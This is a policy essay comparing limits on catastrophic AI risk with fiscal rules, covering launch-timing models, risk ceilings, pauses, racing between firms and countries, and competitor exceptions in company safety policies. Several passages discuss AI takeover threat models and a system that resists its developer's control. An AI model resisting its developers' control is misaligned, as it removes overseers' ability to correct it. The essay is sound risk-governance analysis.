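Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting a year is worth twice as much if the developer will know by then whether the model is dangerous. If the developer will learn nothing in that time, waiting has no value and the developer should publish at once.

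Suppose the developer's test never fails a safe model but misses some dangerous ones. Waiting is still better than publishing now if the test catches more than about 71 percent of dangerous models. Below that, the missed dangers and the lost year outweigh what the developer learns.

Option value also depends on the choice being irreversible. Suppose the developer hosts the model for the first year and withdraws it if it proves dangerous, and that a dangerous model does a quarter of its damage in that year. The expected value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 20), or 14, which is better than waiting. But if a hosted model could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe before anyone withdrew it, hosting it would be as irreversible as publishing it.

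In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI far more capable than people. In one of his models, the risk of launching starts at one of seven levels from 1 percent to 99 percent, and nobody knows at first which it is. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the probability that it fails the test equals its current risk. The best plan is a rule that sets an early launch after repeated passes and a later one after failures. Bostrom points out that the tests are only worth having if the people in charge will act on the results.

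Some dangers may show up only once AI is in use, which weakens the case for waiting. Lashkari notes that decisions to adopt AI and information about its dangers develop together. A developer may therefore learn less from a year in the laboratory than from a limited release.

### Waiting also costs something nobody can give back

The main objection is that delay also does irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure, and a cure that arrives a year late can't help those who died during that year. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and leaving the disease untreated.

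In his simplest model, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone faced only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

That calculation only compares launching now with never launching. Waiting can be better than either if safety is improving. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is

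t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m0, which is 1/40, and m1, which is 1/1,400. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent it is about eight months, and at 5 percent the model favours launching immediately.

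In both cases with a delay, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or about 19 percent. Until then, another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. After that, waiting harms the average person more than it helps. This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants a 1 percent limit has to say what is wrong with it.

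Delay can also use up a lead over less careful rivals. A developer six months ahead can spend those months on safety, but only once. Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to backfire. Work may continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. Better hardware may accumulate during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. A pause meant to be temporary may also become permanent.

Environmental economists have had a version of this argument for decades. Kolstad (1996) modelled climate policy with two irreversibilities. Greenhouse gases stay in the air, which favours acting early, but a power company can't recover money spent on cleaner plants, which favours waiting to see whether they are necessary. Sunstein argues more generally in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own, so a rule against irreversible harm may forbid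 every option.

According to Kolstad's work, the permanence of emissions should change today's decision only if a later government, on learning that the damage is worse than expected, would want to cut emissions below zero. That might not happen if climate damage is modest, but the condition clearly holds for an unrecoverable catastrophe, because no amount of later caution would be enough.

Another reply is that Bostrom's result depends heavily on whose survival counts. He uses a death rate of one in 40 a year, which is a rate for individual people. Humanity as a whole is in much less danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. If humanity can expect another 10,000 years without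 superintelligence, the rate in the formula becomes 1/10,000 instead of 1/40. With the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk at launch then falls from 19 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

Bostrom deliberately leaves this perspective out and considers only the interests of people now alive. In the online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and stresses that other factors matter for the best timeline overall. Using an earlier timing model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. This difference is a reason not to let the people who would gain most from an early launch set the limit.

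### Putting a number on tolerable risk

Jones also counts only people now alive, but asks how much they should spend to make AI safer, taking it for granted that someone will build it. His rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

- The percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. He suggests at least 0.01.
- The risk itself, which he puts at 1 percent.
- The value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption.

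The product is 0.018, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP would be worthwhile. In his full model, the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. It is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

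These answers concern spending, so they don't translate directly into a limit. But the 1 percent in Jones's main case is a single risk for the whole world over about a decade, while the AI Futures Project's example would allow each company that much every month. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops, so a society can't settle how much to spend on safety before deciding how fast to develop AI.

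Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk is tolerable for a planner who can keep humans in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year, or hand it to AI. If the AI shares human goals, growth rises to 30 percent. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year, and the answer then depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, the utility of consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is 1 − 1/C. Someone consuming 100 times the minimum already has 99 percent of the maximum possible utility, so even explosive growth can't justify much risk of death. At a coefficient of 1, utility is the logarithm of C and has no upper limit.

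The published figures also depend on a less visible assumption, because they can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. That ratio looks like a yearly income in dollars divided by a subsistence level of one dollar a year. Measured against the World Bank's poverty line of about $3 a day, the same income is closer to 50 times the minimum. The last column applies the same formulas to that ratio.

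| Coefficient of risk aversion | Tolerable extinction risk, as published | Tolerable risk if people consume 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 (the main case) | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

In the main case, the tolerable risk rises about thirtyfold. Growiec and Prettner are still right that this level is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but their figure of 0.28 percent is much less robust than it looks. Their planner also gains only from higher consumption, while Bostrom's people gain extra centuries of life, each worth as much as the last in his simplest model. This is the main reason he can tolerate so much more risk. Jones mentions a similar result from his earlier work, in which fairly large risks became worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

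### What this means for the limit

All of these models treat extinction as final, yet their results range from 0.001 percent to 97 percent. Irreversibility therefore can't settle how tight a limit should be, which also depends on whether future generations count, whether the gain is longer life or only greater wealth, and how fast safety is improving.

It also depends on the alternative. The AI Futures Project's limit would leave a 40 percent chance of takeover. That is more than Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept in the main case, and about twice the risk at which launching is optimal in Bostrom's model if safety improves by 10 percent a year. But developing AI at full speed would be more dangerous, and a government that can't stop its rivals may have nothing better to choose. In that case 40 percent is the least bad option, but that doesn't make the risk worth taking.

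Irreversibility has clearer implications for when a limit should be strict. The limit should be strictest for steps that can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are still unknown, and looser where a developer can withdraw the model before it does lasting harm. It should also be strict when tests will soon reveal a lot, and open to revision after they do. A pause has no option value if nobody uses it to run informative tests or improve safety, and during it people continue to die from causes that AI might help prevent.

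## Can a breach be corrected or punished afterwards?

By the time statisticians can show that a government borrowed too much, it has already spent the money, so fiscal rules work mainly by correcting or punishing breaches afterwards. The EU does this through the Excessive Deficit Procedure, which *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) describes as a sequence of costly budget adjustments and possible sanctions. A limit on AI risk could be enforced in the same order, with a regulator punishing a developer or making it slow down after assessors found that it had taken more risk than allowed. That would work only if slowing down reduced the danger and somebody was left who was able and willing to punish.

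### Halting may not bring the hazard under the ceiling

In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer that halts eliminates the step hazard but keeps the state hazard of the model it already has. If the state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, the developer can't comply even by halting, and the hazard falls only as fast as safety research adds to knowledge.

Gan's scenario treats the frontier as a single developer with a ceiling of 0.0492 a month. Split among three companies, that is about 1.6 percent each, somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's 1 percent. At full speed, the developer crosses the ceiling after 13.1 months. The table applies Gan's formulas to a developer that ignores the ceiling, halts later, and then puts all its computing power into safety research.

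| Month of the halt | Hazard per month before | Hazard per month just after | Months until back under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe in those months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | – |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 15% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 43% |
| 18 (just before the final milestone) | 1.20 | 0.60 | 10.6 | 90% |

Halting ends the breach at once only if the developer halts within a little under two months of it. A developer that halts later stays in breach even while doing exactly what the regulator wants. A government that overshoots its debt limit pays some extra interest while it gets back under the limit, but the developer in the last row would very probably cause the catastrophe while obeying the correction order. Carrying on might even be safer, because Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends at the final milestone, for example because AI that is still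 under control can then help to align its successors.

Gan leaves out one remedy, withdrawing the newest model, which would cut the state hazard immediately. That would probably be enough for most misuse, but it is less reliable against the danger Gan has in mind, a system that resists its developer's control.

### How long the knowledge takes to build

Safety research needs time, and Gan works out the least it could need. Suppose the final model would have a state hazard of h a month if nobody had learned anything about making it safe, and the ceiling is c. Knowledge of S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so compliance requires

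h × e^(−S) ≤ c, or S ≥ ln(h/c).

If knowledge can grow by at most m a month, building that much takes at least ln(h/c)/m months.

In the scenario, the hazard h is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Returning to the ceiling means halving it nearly six times, a fall of ln(57), or about 4.05, on a log scale. At full speed, the developer gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and adds 0.086 to its safety knowledge each month. Giving safety researchers all of it would provide 20 times as much computing power, but Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so they would learn only 2.74 times as fast. That raises m, the monthly gain in knowledge, to about 0.236. The hazard would then halve every 2.9 months and reach the ceiling after 4.05/0.236, or 17.2, months.

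The deadline in the scenario is 30 months, a year later than at full speed. The minimum of 17.2 months fits within it, but that figure depends on how productive safety research is. At half the assumed productivity, the minimum doubles to 34 months. Meeting the deadline requires productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the value Gan fitted. A regulator that can't rule out a lower value can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline under any plan. A finance minister who falls behind schedule can usually raise taxes further, but Gan's minimum already assumes that every chip does safety research the whole time.

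No real plan reaches the minimum, since the developer also has to build the model. Gan's best candidate is to learn first and develop afterwards:

- For the first 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research and capability stands still.
- The developer then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the other seven-eighths stay in safety research.

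This plan needs a productivity of at least 0.69 of the fitted value, because the step hazard returns when development resumes and the developer needs one more halving to offset it. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at 0.69 and 2 percent at the fitted value, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

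Learning first also depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan requires higher productivity than the fitted value. This result should encourage people who think today's alignment methods will carry over, but those who doubt it have little reason to rely on the 8 percent figure.

### Pausing too late

A developer that has spent its early months at full speed can't use this plan. Gan compares pauses of the same length that start at different dates, and gives three conditions for a pause to keep both promises. First, the hazard must not have passed the ceiling before the pause. Second, the hazard must stay under the ceiling during the pause, which depends on the state hazard of the model the developer is holding. Third, the pause must be long enough to protect everything that follows, but no longer than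 the deadline allows. A developer that fails the first condition can't correct this later, because further research doesn't change the hazard in past months.

The conditions are stricter than they look. A 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the total probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. It still breaks the ceiling near the end, when the strongest models arrive. Holding the ceiling would take 17.2 months of this kind of pause. (That it equals the earlier minimum is a coincidence.)

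Pausing also becomes steadily less useful as development proceeds. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause with the usual amount of safety research reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. Later pauses reduce it by less, because the model on hold is more dangerous and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. By month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes. Moving research computing power into safety postpones that point only to month 16.7. Fiscal correction has nothing quite like this, although budget cuts in a deep recession come close.

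There is a case for waiting a little before pausing, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons learned from them may stay relevant for longer. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge fades, the best start for a year-long pause moves from month 0 to month 9.2. The gain is small, with a final risk of 27 percent instead of 30 percent.

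### When slowing down adds risk

Catastrophic AI risk differs most from public debt when safety research achieves nothing. Borrowing less always leaves a government with less new debt, but developing more slowly can increase the probability of catastrophe. A slower developer takes the same steps, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends longer at each level of capability and so accumulates more state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power lengthens the period from 18 to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research yields no protection. Under the same assumption, forcing the developer to use models 21 months old for its research raises the probability by 16.8 points, because that rule slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

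A developer can add safety research without slowing down by taking computing power from customers. Under the main assumptions of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, this cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. This reduces risk less than a good early pause would, but it can't backfire in the same way because every model still arrives on its original date.

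Pauses also create what is usually called compute overhang, in which chips keep accumulating while development stands still, so progress is faster when it resumes. Gan finds that this can help. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it, because the developer then spends less time at each dangerous level. After month 12.8, the same pause raises the risk. The early benefit depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous however fast the developer takes it. If people need time to notice trouble and react, moving faster is more dangerous, and the overhang raises the risk.

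Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* takes a pessimistic view. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back AI software but keep building data centres. In it, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an AI-driven surge in capability about five times faster. Forethought calculates from this that a surge after the agreement collapsed would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. At the 2040 speed, a surge that would have taken a year could be over in a day. These figures are extrapolated from a rough rule of thumb, and I wouldn't put much weight on the 600, but the direction seems right. A long pause that ends badly may leave the world in a worse position than no pause, so whether a pause is a good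 bet depends on how likely it is to hold.

### How much to trust these numbers

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to three figures, 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent, which are all judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also adds further assumptions, such as an even split between state and step hazard and a steep rise in hazard near the end.

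Other forecasts are lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same formula would reduce the minimum from 17.2 months to about 10.5 and the necessary productivity from 0.57 to 0.35. The requirement to learn before the dangerous models arrive is much more robust than any of these figures, because it follows from a low ceiling, a high final hazard and a limit on how fast people learn.

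The ceiling also limits total risk less than it appears to. A developer that kept the hazard at exactly 0.0492 a month for 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of 1.48, which is a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The ceiling alone therefore allows a total risk slightly higher than the full-speed risk it is supposed to reduce. The plans above do far better because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator that wants a low total has to limit the total directly, with a risk budget alongside the ceiling.

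### Why governments obey fiscal rules at all

If correction is unreliable, the threat of punishment might at least prevent the breach. Economists have a fairly developed theory of this for public budgets, which starts from a conflict between discipline and flexibility. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models people who expect to be tempted to overspend but also to learn things that may justify spending more. Limiting their own options protects them from temptation but also stops them from responding to what they learn. The best rule in this model always includes a minimum level of saving, which for a government amounts to a limit on the deficit.

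This result assumes compliance. Halac and Yared point out that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. In their model, the government can borrow as much as it likes, and society can only penalize it for doing so. The government knows better than anyone how badly it needs the money, and it gives too little weight to the future.

Suppose some extra spending is worth 10 today and costs 12 later, so society loses 2. A government that counts future costs at 60 percent puts the cost at 7.2 and goes ahead. If breaking a fiscal rule also brings a later penalty of 5, the government puts the total cost at 0.6 × (12 + 5), or 10.2, and does not spend. In an emergency, the same spending might be worth 20. The government then breaks the rule and accepts the penalty, and society still gains 3 after subtracting both the later cost and the penalty.

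Halac and Yared show that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a simple deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches do worse, because penalties hurt society as well as the government. Occasional breaches can be part of the best rule when penalties are weak and severe emergencies are rare. The limit should be looser when the available penalties are weaker.

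Sometimes nobody outside the government can impose a penalty. Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement* adds the requirement that future governments must be willing to carry out the punishment. In their later working paper, that punishment is a spell of overspending. A government that cares somewhat about the future obeys because a breach would release its successors from the rule too. Something like this happened in Chile, where a government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration went on ignoring it.

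### When the breach disables the punishment

All of these penalties come later, when the government or a successor is in office and whoever imposes the penalty is no weaker than before. In the example, a penalty of 5 was just enough to deter the government, which would have overspent at anything below about 4.7. If there were a 10 percent chance that the breach left nobody able to impose the penalty, the expected penalty would fall to 4.5 and the government would overspend.

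An AI developer could escape punishment in two ways, which affect its incentives differently. The first is a catastrophe in which the developer loses everything too. The prospect of that loss is some deterrent, even without a court to impose it, but the developer weighs only its own loss, which is a tiny part of the total, and may sincerely think the risk is lower than the assessors do. The second is a successful breach. A developer or country that breaks a limit and gains a decisive lead may become too powerful for anyone to punish, and it keeps what it gained. A more serious breach can then bring a smaller expected penalty, which is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

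When penalties are weak, fiscal theory's advice is to loosen the deficit limit until governments will mostly obey it, which gives up some fiscal discipline. This advice doesn't transfer well to limits on extinction risk either, because loosening them until developers will mostly obey means accepting the extra risk, and the developers that are hardest to punish would get the most generous limits.

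The likelihood of a decisive lead is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner of a race would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers, so racing is less attractive than its supporters think. If they are right, punishment after a breach keeps much of its force, at least for breaches that everyone survives.

### A state has more power over companies than over itself

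Much of this pessimism comes from treating a developer like a sovereign government. Halac and Yared assume that the government has full discretion over its budget, because no authority, including a fiscal council, can stop a finance ministry from making a payment. But the state can refuse a company permission to release a model, limit the computing power it uses for research, put inspectors in its offices and prosecute its managers. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models offline the same day.

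A regulator doesn't have to wait for a breach. Gan's alternatives to a ceiling, such as minimum shares of computing power for safety research, apply to what the developer is doing now. Enforcing them requires inspectors who can see how the developer uses its chips, and Gan concedes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A fine on a company also costs society less than a penalty on a government, because it moves money from shareholders to the public instead of making taxpayers pay for their own government's mistake.

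This seems to me the strongest reply to the claim that risk limits can't be enforced, but it has limits. A regulator's biggest threat is to stop a developer's work, which takes services away from customers and may hand the lead to a foreign rival. A state worried about losing a race will hesitate to punish its leading developer. The government in the fiscal models is in a similar position, because punishment hurts it too. Governments also don't always use the powers they have. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, provides for audits of the companies' safety but doesn't limit their speed.

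The same paper suggests how much a common rule could achieve. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk, taking away the contest for first place closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. At 25 percent it closes 69 percent of the gap. (These figures remove the contest first and the shared hazard second. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 percent.)

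### Can rivals discipline each other?

Without a regulator, companies might still restrain themselves out of fear of what their competitors would do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to advance their capability, at a speed between zero and one. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, both companies face a hazard of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up, much like Gan's state hazard. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β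 with its rival's.

The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds. A company that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up 1 − g of progress. If both companies slow down, each loses α per unit of its own lost progress but saves β per unit of its rival's, so the first threshold is a loss of (1 − g)(α − β). The second is the loss to a company that slows down alone, (1 − g)α. In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

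- Below 0.5 the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1 they may settle on either racing or a safe pace. Each would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above 1 mutual racing falls apart, since a company would slow down for a while even if its rival didn't.

In the middle range, a threat can keep both companies at the safe pace. Each stays at it as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The overspending that follows a broken fiscal rule works the same way, by punishing a breach with more of the same behavior. But that overspending is temporary and mostly costs money, while permanent racing exposes everyone to the hazard, including people who had no part in the agreement. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the companies' own loss is modest, since racing gives each about 14 percent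 less expected profit than the safe pace.

The threat also depends on companies discovering a violation quickly. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a company can see what its rival has built internally. A company that cheats gains a lead during the delay and keeps it after its rival starts racing. If the hazard is below the upper threshold, companies can sustain the safe pace only up to some maximum delay. Their formula, applied to a constant hazard, gives a maximum about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. Mutual restraint is therefore most fragile when companies think the danger is moderate, which is probably how many of them see it today. Above the upper threshold, companies can sustain the safe pace whatever the delay, because the risk of disaster is enough to deter cheating.

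Their results on correction are also discouraging. If capability is already far enough ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up costs the companies more than it is worth to them, so they keep racing. The bigger the overshoot, the less they want to correct it. The companies in the model care only about profits, so it leaves out other motives that would help. Executives who also want to avoid catastrophe for reasons other than profit should be easier to restrain.

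*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes a more favorable assumption about stopping. It assumes that all the danger comes from developing, so a company that stops adds no further risk. When each company can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. When each finds out only slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each is convinced enough that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first.

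### Punishment between countries

No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so an agreement between them has to rely on what each can do to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines when the threat to resume development would deter a country from advancing in secret during a joint pause. In its example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, open racing 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

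A 32 percent chance of detection is a low bar, which makes inspections easier to design. It is less reassuring to a risk manager, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan also says that no evidence guides the payoff values behind the 32 percent, so the figure is only an illustration.

Punishment has to come before the cheating country pulls ahead, and the time available shrinks as the pause continues. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Because both countries keep adding chips, that falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. With the example's monitoring costs, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if those costs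 are halved.

A late discovery brings no punishment in this model, because Gan treats being overtaken as final. That assumption may be too strong. In the same scenario, a leader that let itself be overtaken and restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first, since its own research is so much faster. If the injured country does resume in time, catastrophe becomes more likely. In the example, the probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. The threat to resume is credible only because getting back into the race is worth more to the injured country than the extra risk and expense.

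Harsher punishments may be hard to carry out. Plan A would place each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that this threat would work, because the injured country would have to detect the violation very quickly, destroy the data centres before the violator could defend them, and be willing to do so. Even a delay of several days could be too long, but Forethought worries most that the country would be unwilling. If the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their data centres, and American developers might already have copied their weights elsewhere. By Forethought's estimate, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to about a tenth, so retaliating would leave it further behind.

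Forethought's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone had time to check it.

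## Can a limit have an emergency exception if nothing can be repaid later?

A fiscal rule with no exceptions would force a government to raise taxes or cut spending during a war or a pandemic. Escape clauses avoid this by letting the government borrow now and repay later. A developer under a limit on AI risk could face emergencies too, such as a much less careful rival about to take the lead, but it can't later undo the extra risk it takes in response.

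### Why borrowing in an emergency makes sense

The standard argument comes from Robert Barro's *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979). Taxes do damage beyond the money they collect, because they lead people to work, invest and trade less. This damage rises faster than the tax rate, because each further increase stops activity that was worth more than what earlier increases stopped. Keeping the rate steady, which economists call tax smoothing, therefore does less harm than letting it jump in bad years.

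Suppose the damage from taxation, as a share of GDP, is half the square of the tax rate. A government that normally taxes 30 percent of GDP causes damage of 4.5 percent of GDP a year. Now a war costs it an extra 30 percent of GDP.

- If it pays at once, the tax rate goes to 60 percent for a year and the damage to 18 percent, which is 13.5 points more than usual.
- If it taxes 33 percent for ten years instead, it borrows 27 percent of GDP in the first year and repays 3 percent in each of the next nine (assuming that the interest rate equals the growth rate). The extra damage is about 0.95 points a year, or 9.5 points in all.

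Taxpayers pay the same amount either way, but borrowing avoids almost a third of the damage. In practice, repayment can take much longer. Britain borrowed from the United States at the end of the Second World War and made its last payment in December 2006.

Barro's argument only covers temporary needs. A government that expects to spend more every year has no temporary increase to spread out, so it should raise taxes now. Similarly, Germany's constitution lets parliament suspend the country's "debt brake" in a natural disaster or another emergency outside the state's control, but only by a majority of all its members and with a repayment plan. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund. The court found that the government hadn't shown how the later spending related to the emergency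 and couldn't save borrowing rights for future years.

### What changes when the limit is on risk

Spreading risk evenly over time does not in itself improve the chance of survival, which depends on the cumulative hazard. A hazard of 0.02 in one month and zero in the next adds up to the same total as 0.01 in each. An exception can be worthwhile only if taking the risk during the emergency improves safety more than taking it at another time would.

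Catastrophic risk also can't be repaid, although a developer can sometimes offset extra risk by taking less later. In an example from the AI Futures Project, three companies each incur a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month for 18 months. The cumulative hazard is 0.54, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If an emergency doubles every company's limit for six months and none of them cuts back afterwards, the hazard rises to 0.72 and the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent.

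If the emergency comes in the first six months, the companies can still meet the original total by keeping to 0.5 percent a month for the remaining year. If it comes in the last six, they have already used two-thirds of the budget and have no later months in which to offset the extra risk. Rivals are most likely to claim an emergency near the end, when the prize looks close.

That is probably also when an exception is most dangerous. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the same short burst of speed could carry about 17 times as much risk just before the final milestone as in month 14. Government borrowing in a recession usually eases it, because the spending keeps people in work, but a developer that speeds up because the situation is already dangerous may make it worse.

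### Taking a risk to avoid a larger one

The best case for an exception is that other developers also pose risks. Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability before a careless rival. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company arrives first and 50 percent if the rival does. By suspending its limit, the careful company could raise its chance of arriving first to 80 percent, but its own risk would rise to 15 percent.

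| | Chance the careful company is first | Its risk if first | Rival's risk if first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the limit | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| It uses an exception and the rival doesn't react | 80% | 15% | 50% | 22% |
| It uses an exception and the rival speeds up too | 60% | 15% | 60% | 33% |

A limit with no exception would forbid the option in the second row, which is the safest. But the exception only helps if the rival really is careless. Even if the rival doesn't react, its risk has to be above 30 percent for the exception to reduce the total risk. With the figures in the table, the exception also stops being worthwhile if the rival is more than about 36 percent likely to react by speeding up.

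The AI Futures Project has this kind of exception in mind for the United States, which would relax its limit if China accelerates, or respond in kind if China regulates too. The project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. But it thinks much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If so, American companies that speed up also speed up their Chinese competitors. The project adds that the American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so China might benefit from a rushed American model soon after its developer does.

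There is still a case for relaxing the limit. China could accelerate for its own reasons, and an American government that had promised never to respond might repeal the limit entirely. But China's acceleration is a weak reason for an exception if American speed helped cause it. The project doesn't specify how much Chinese acceleration would justify an exception, or how far the limit could then rise.

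### Exceptions in company policies

Several AI companies already have something like an escape clause for competition. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of thirteen organisations in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the research centre GovAI. They found that at least six compare risk with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. A company that does this might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

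OpenAI has the most detailed conditions for an exception. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

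OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying it in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI did this without waiting for anyone else, which shows that it doesn't always follow its competitors, but a two-week pause gives up little and so is a fairly weak test of its resolve.

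Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had an exception much closer to a fiscal escape clause. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. By 2024, the exception required only that a rival posed a serious risk and was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

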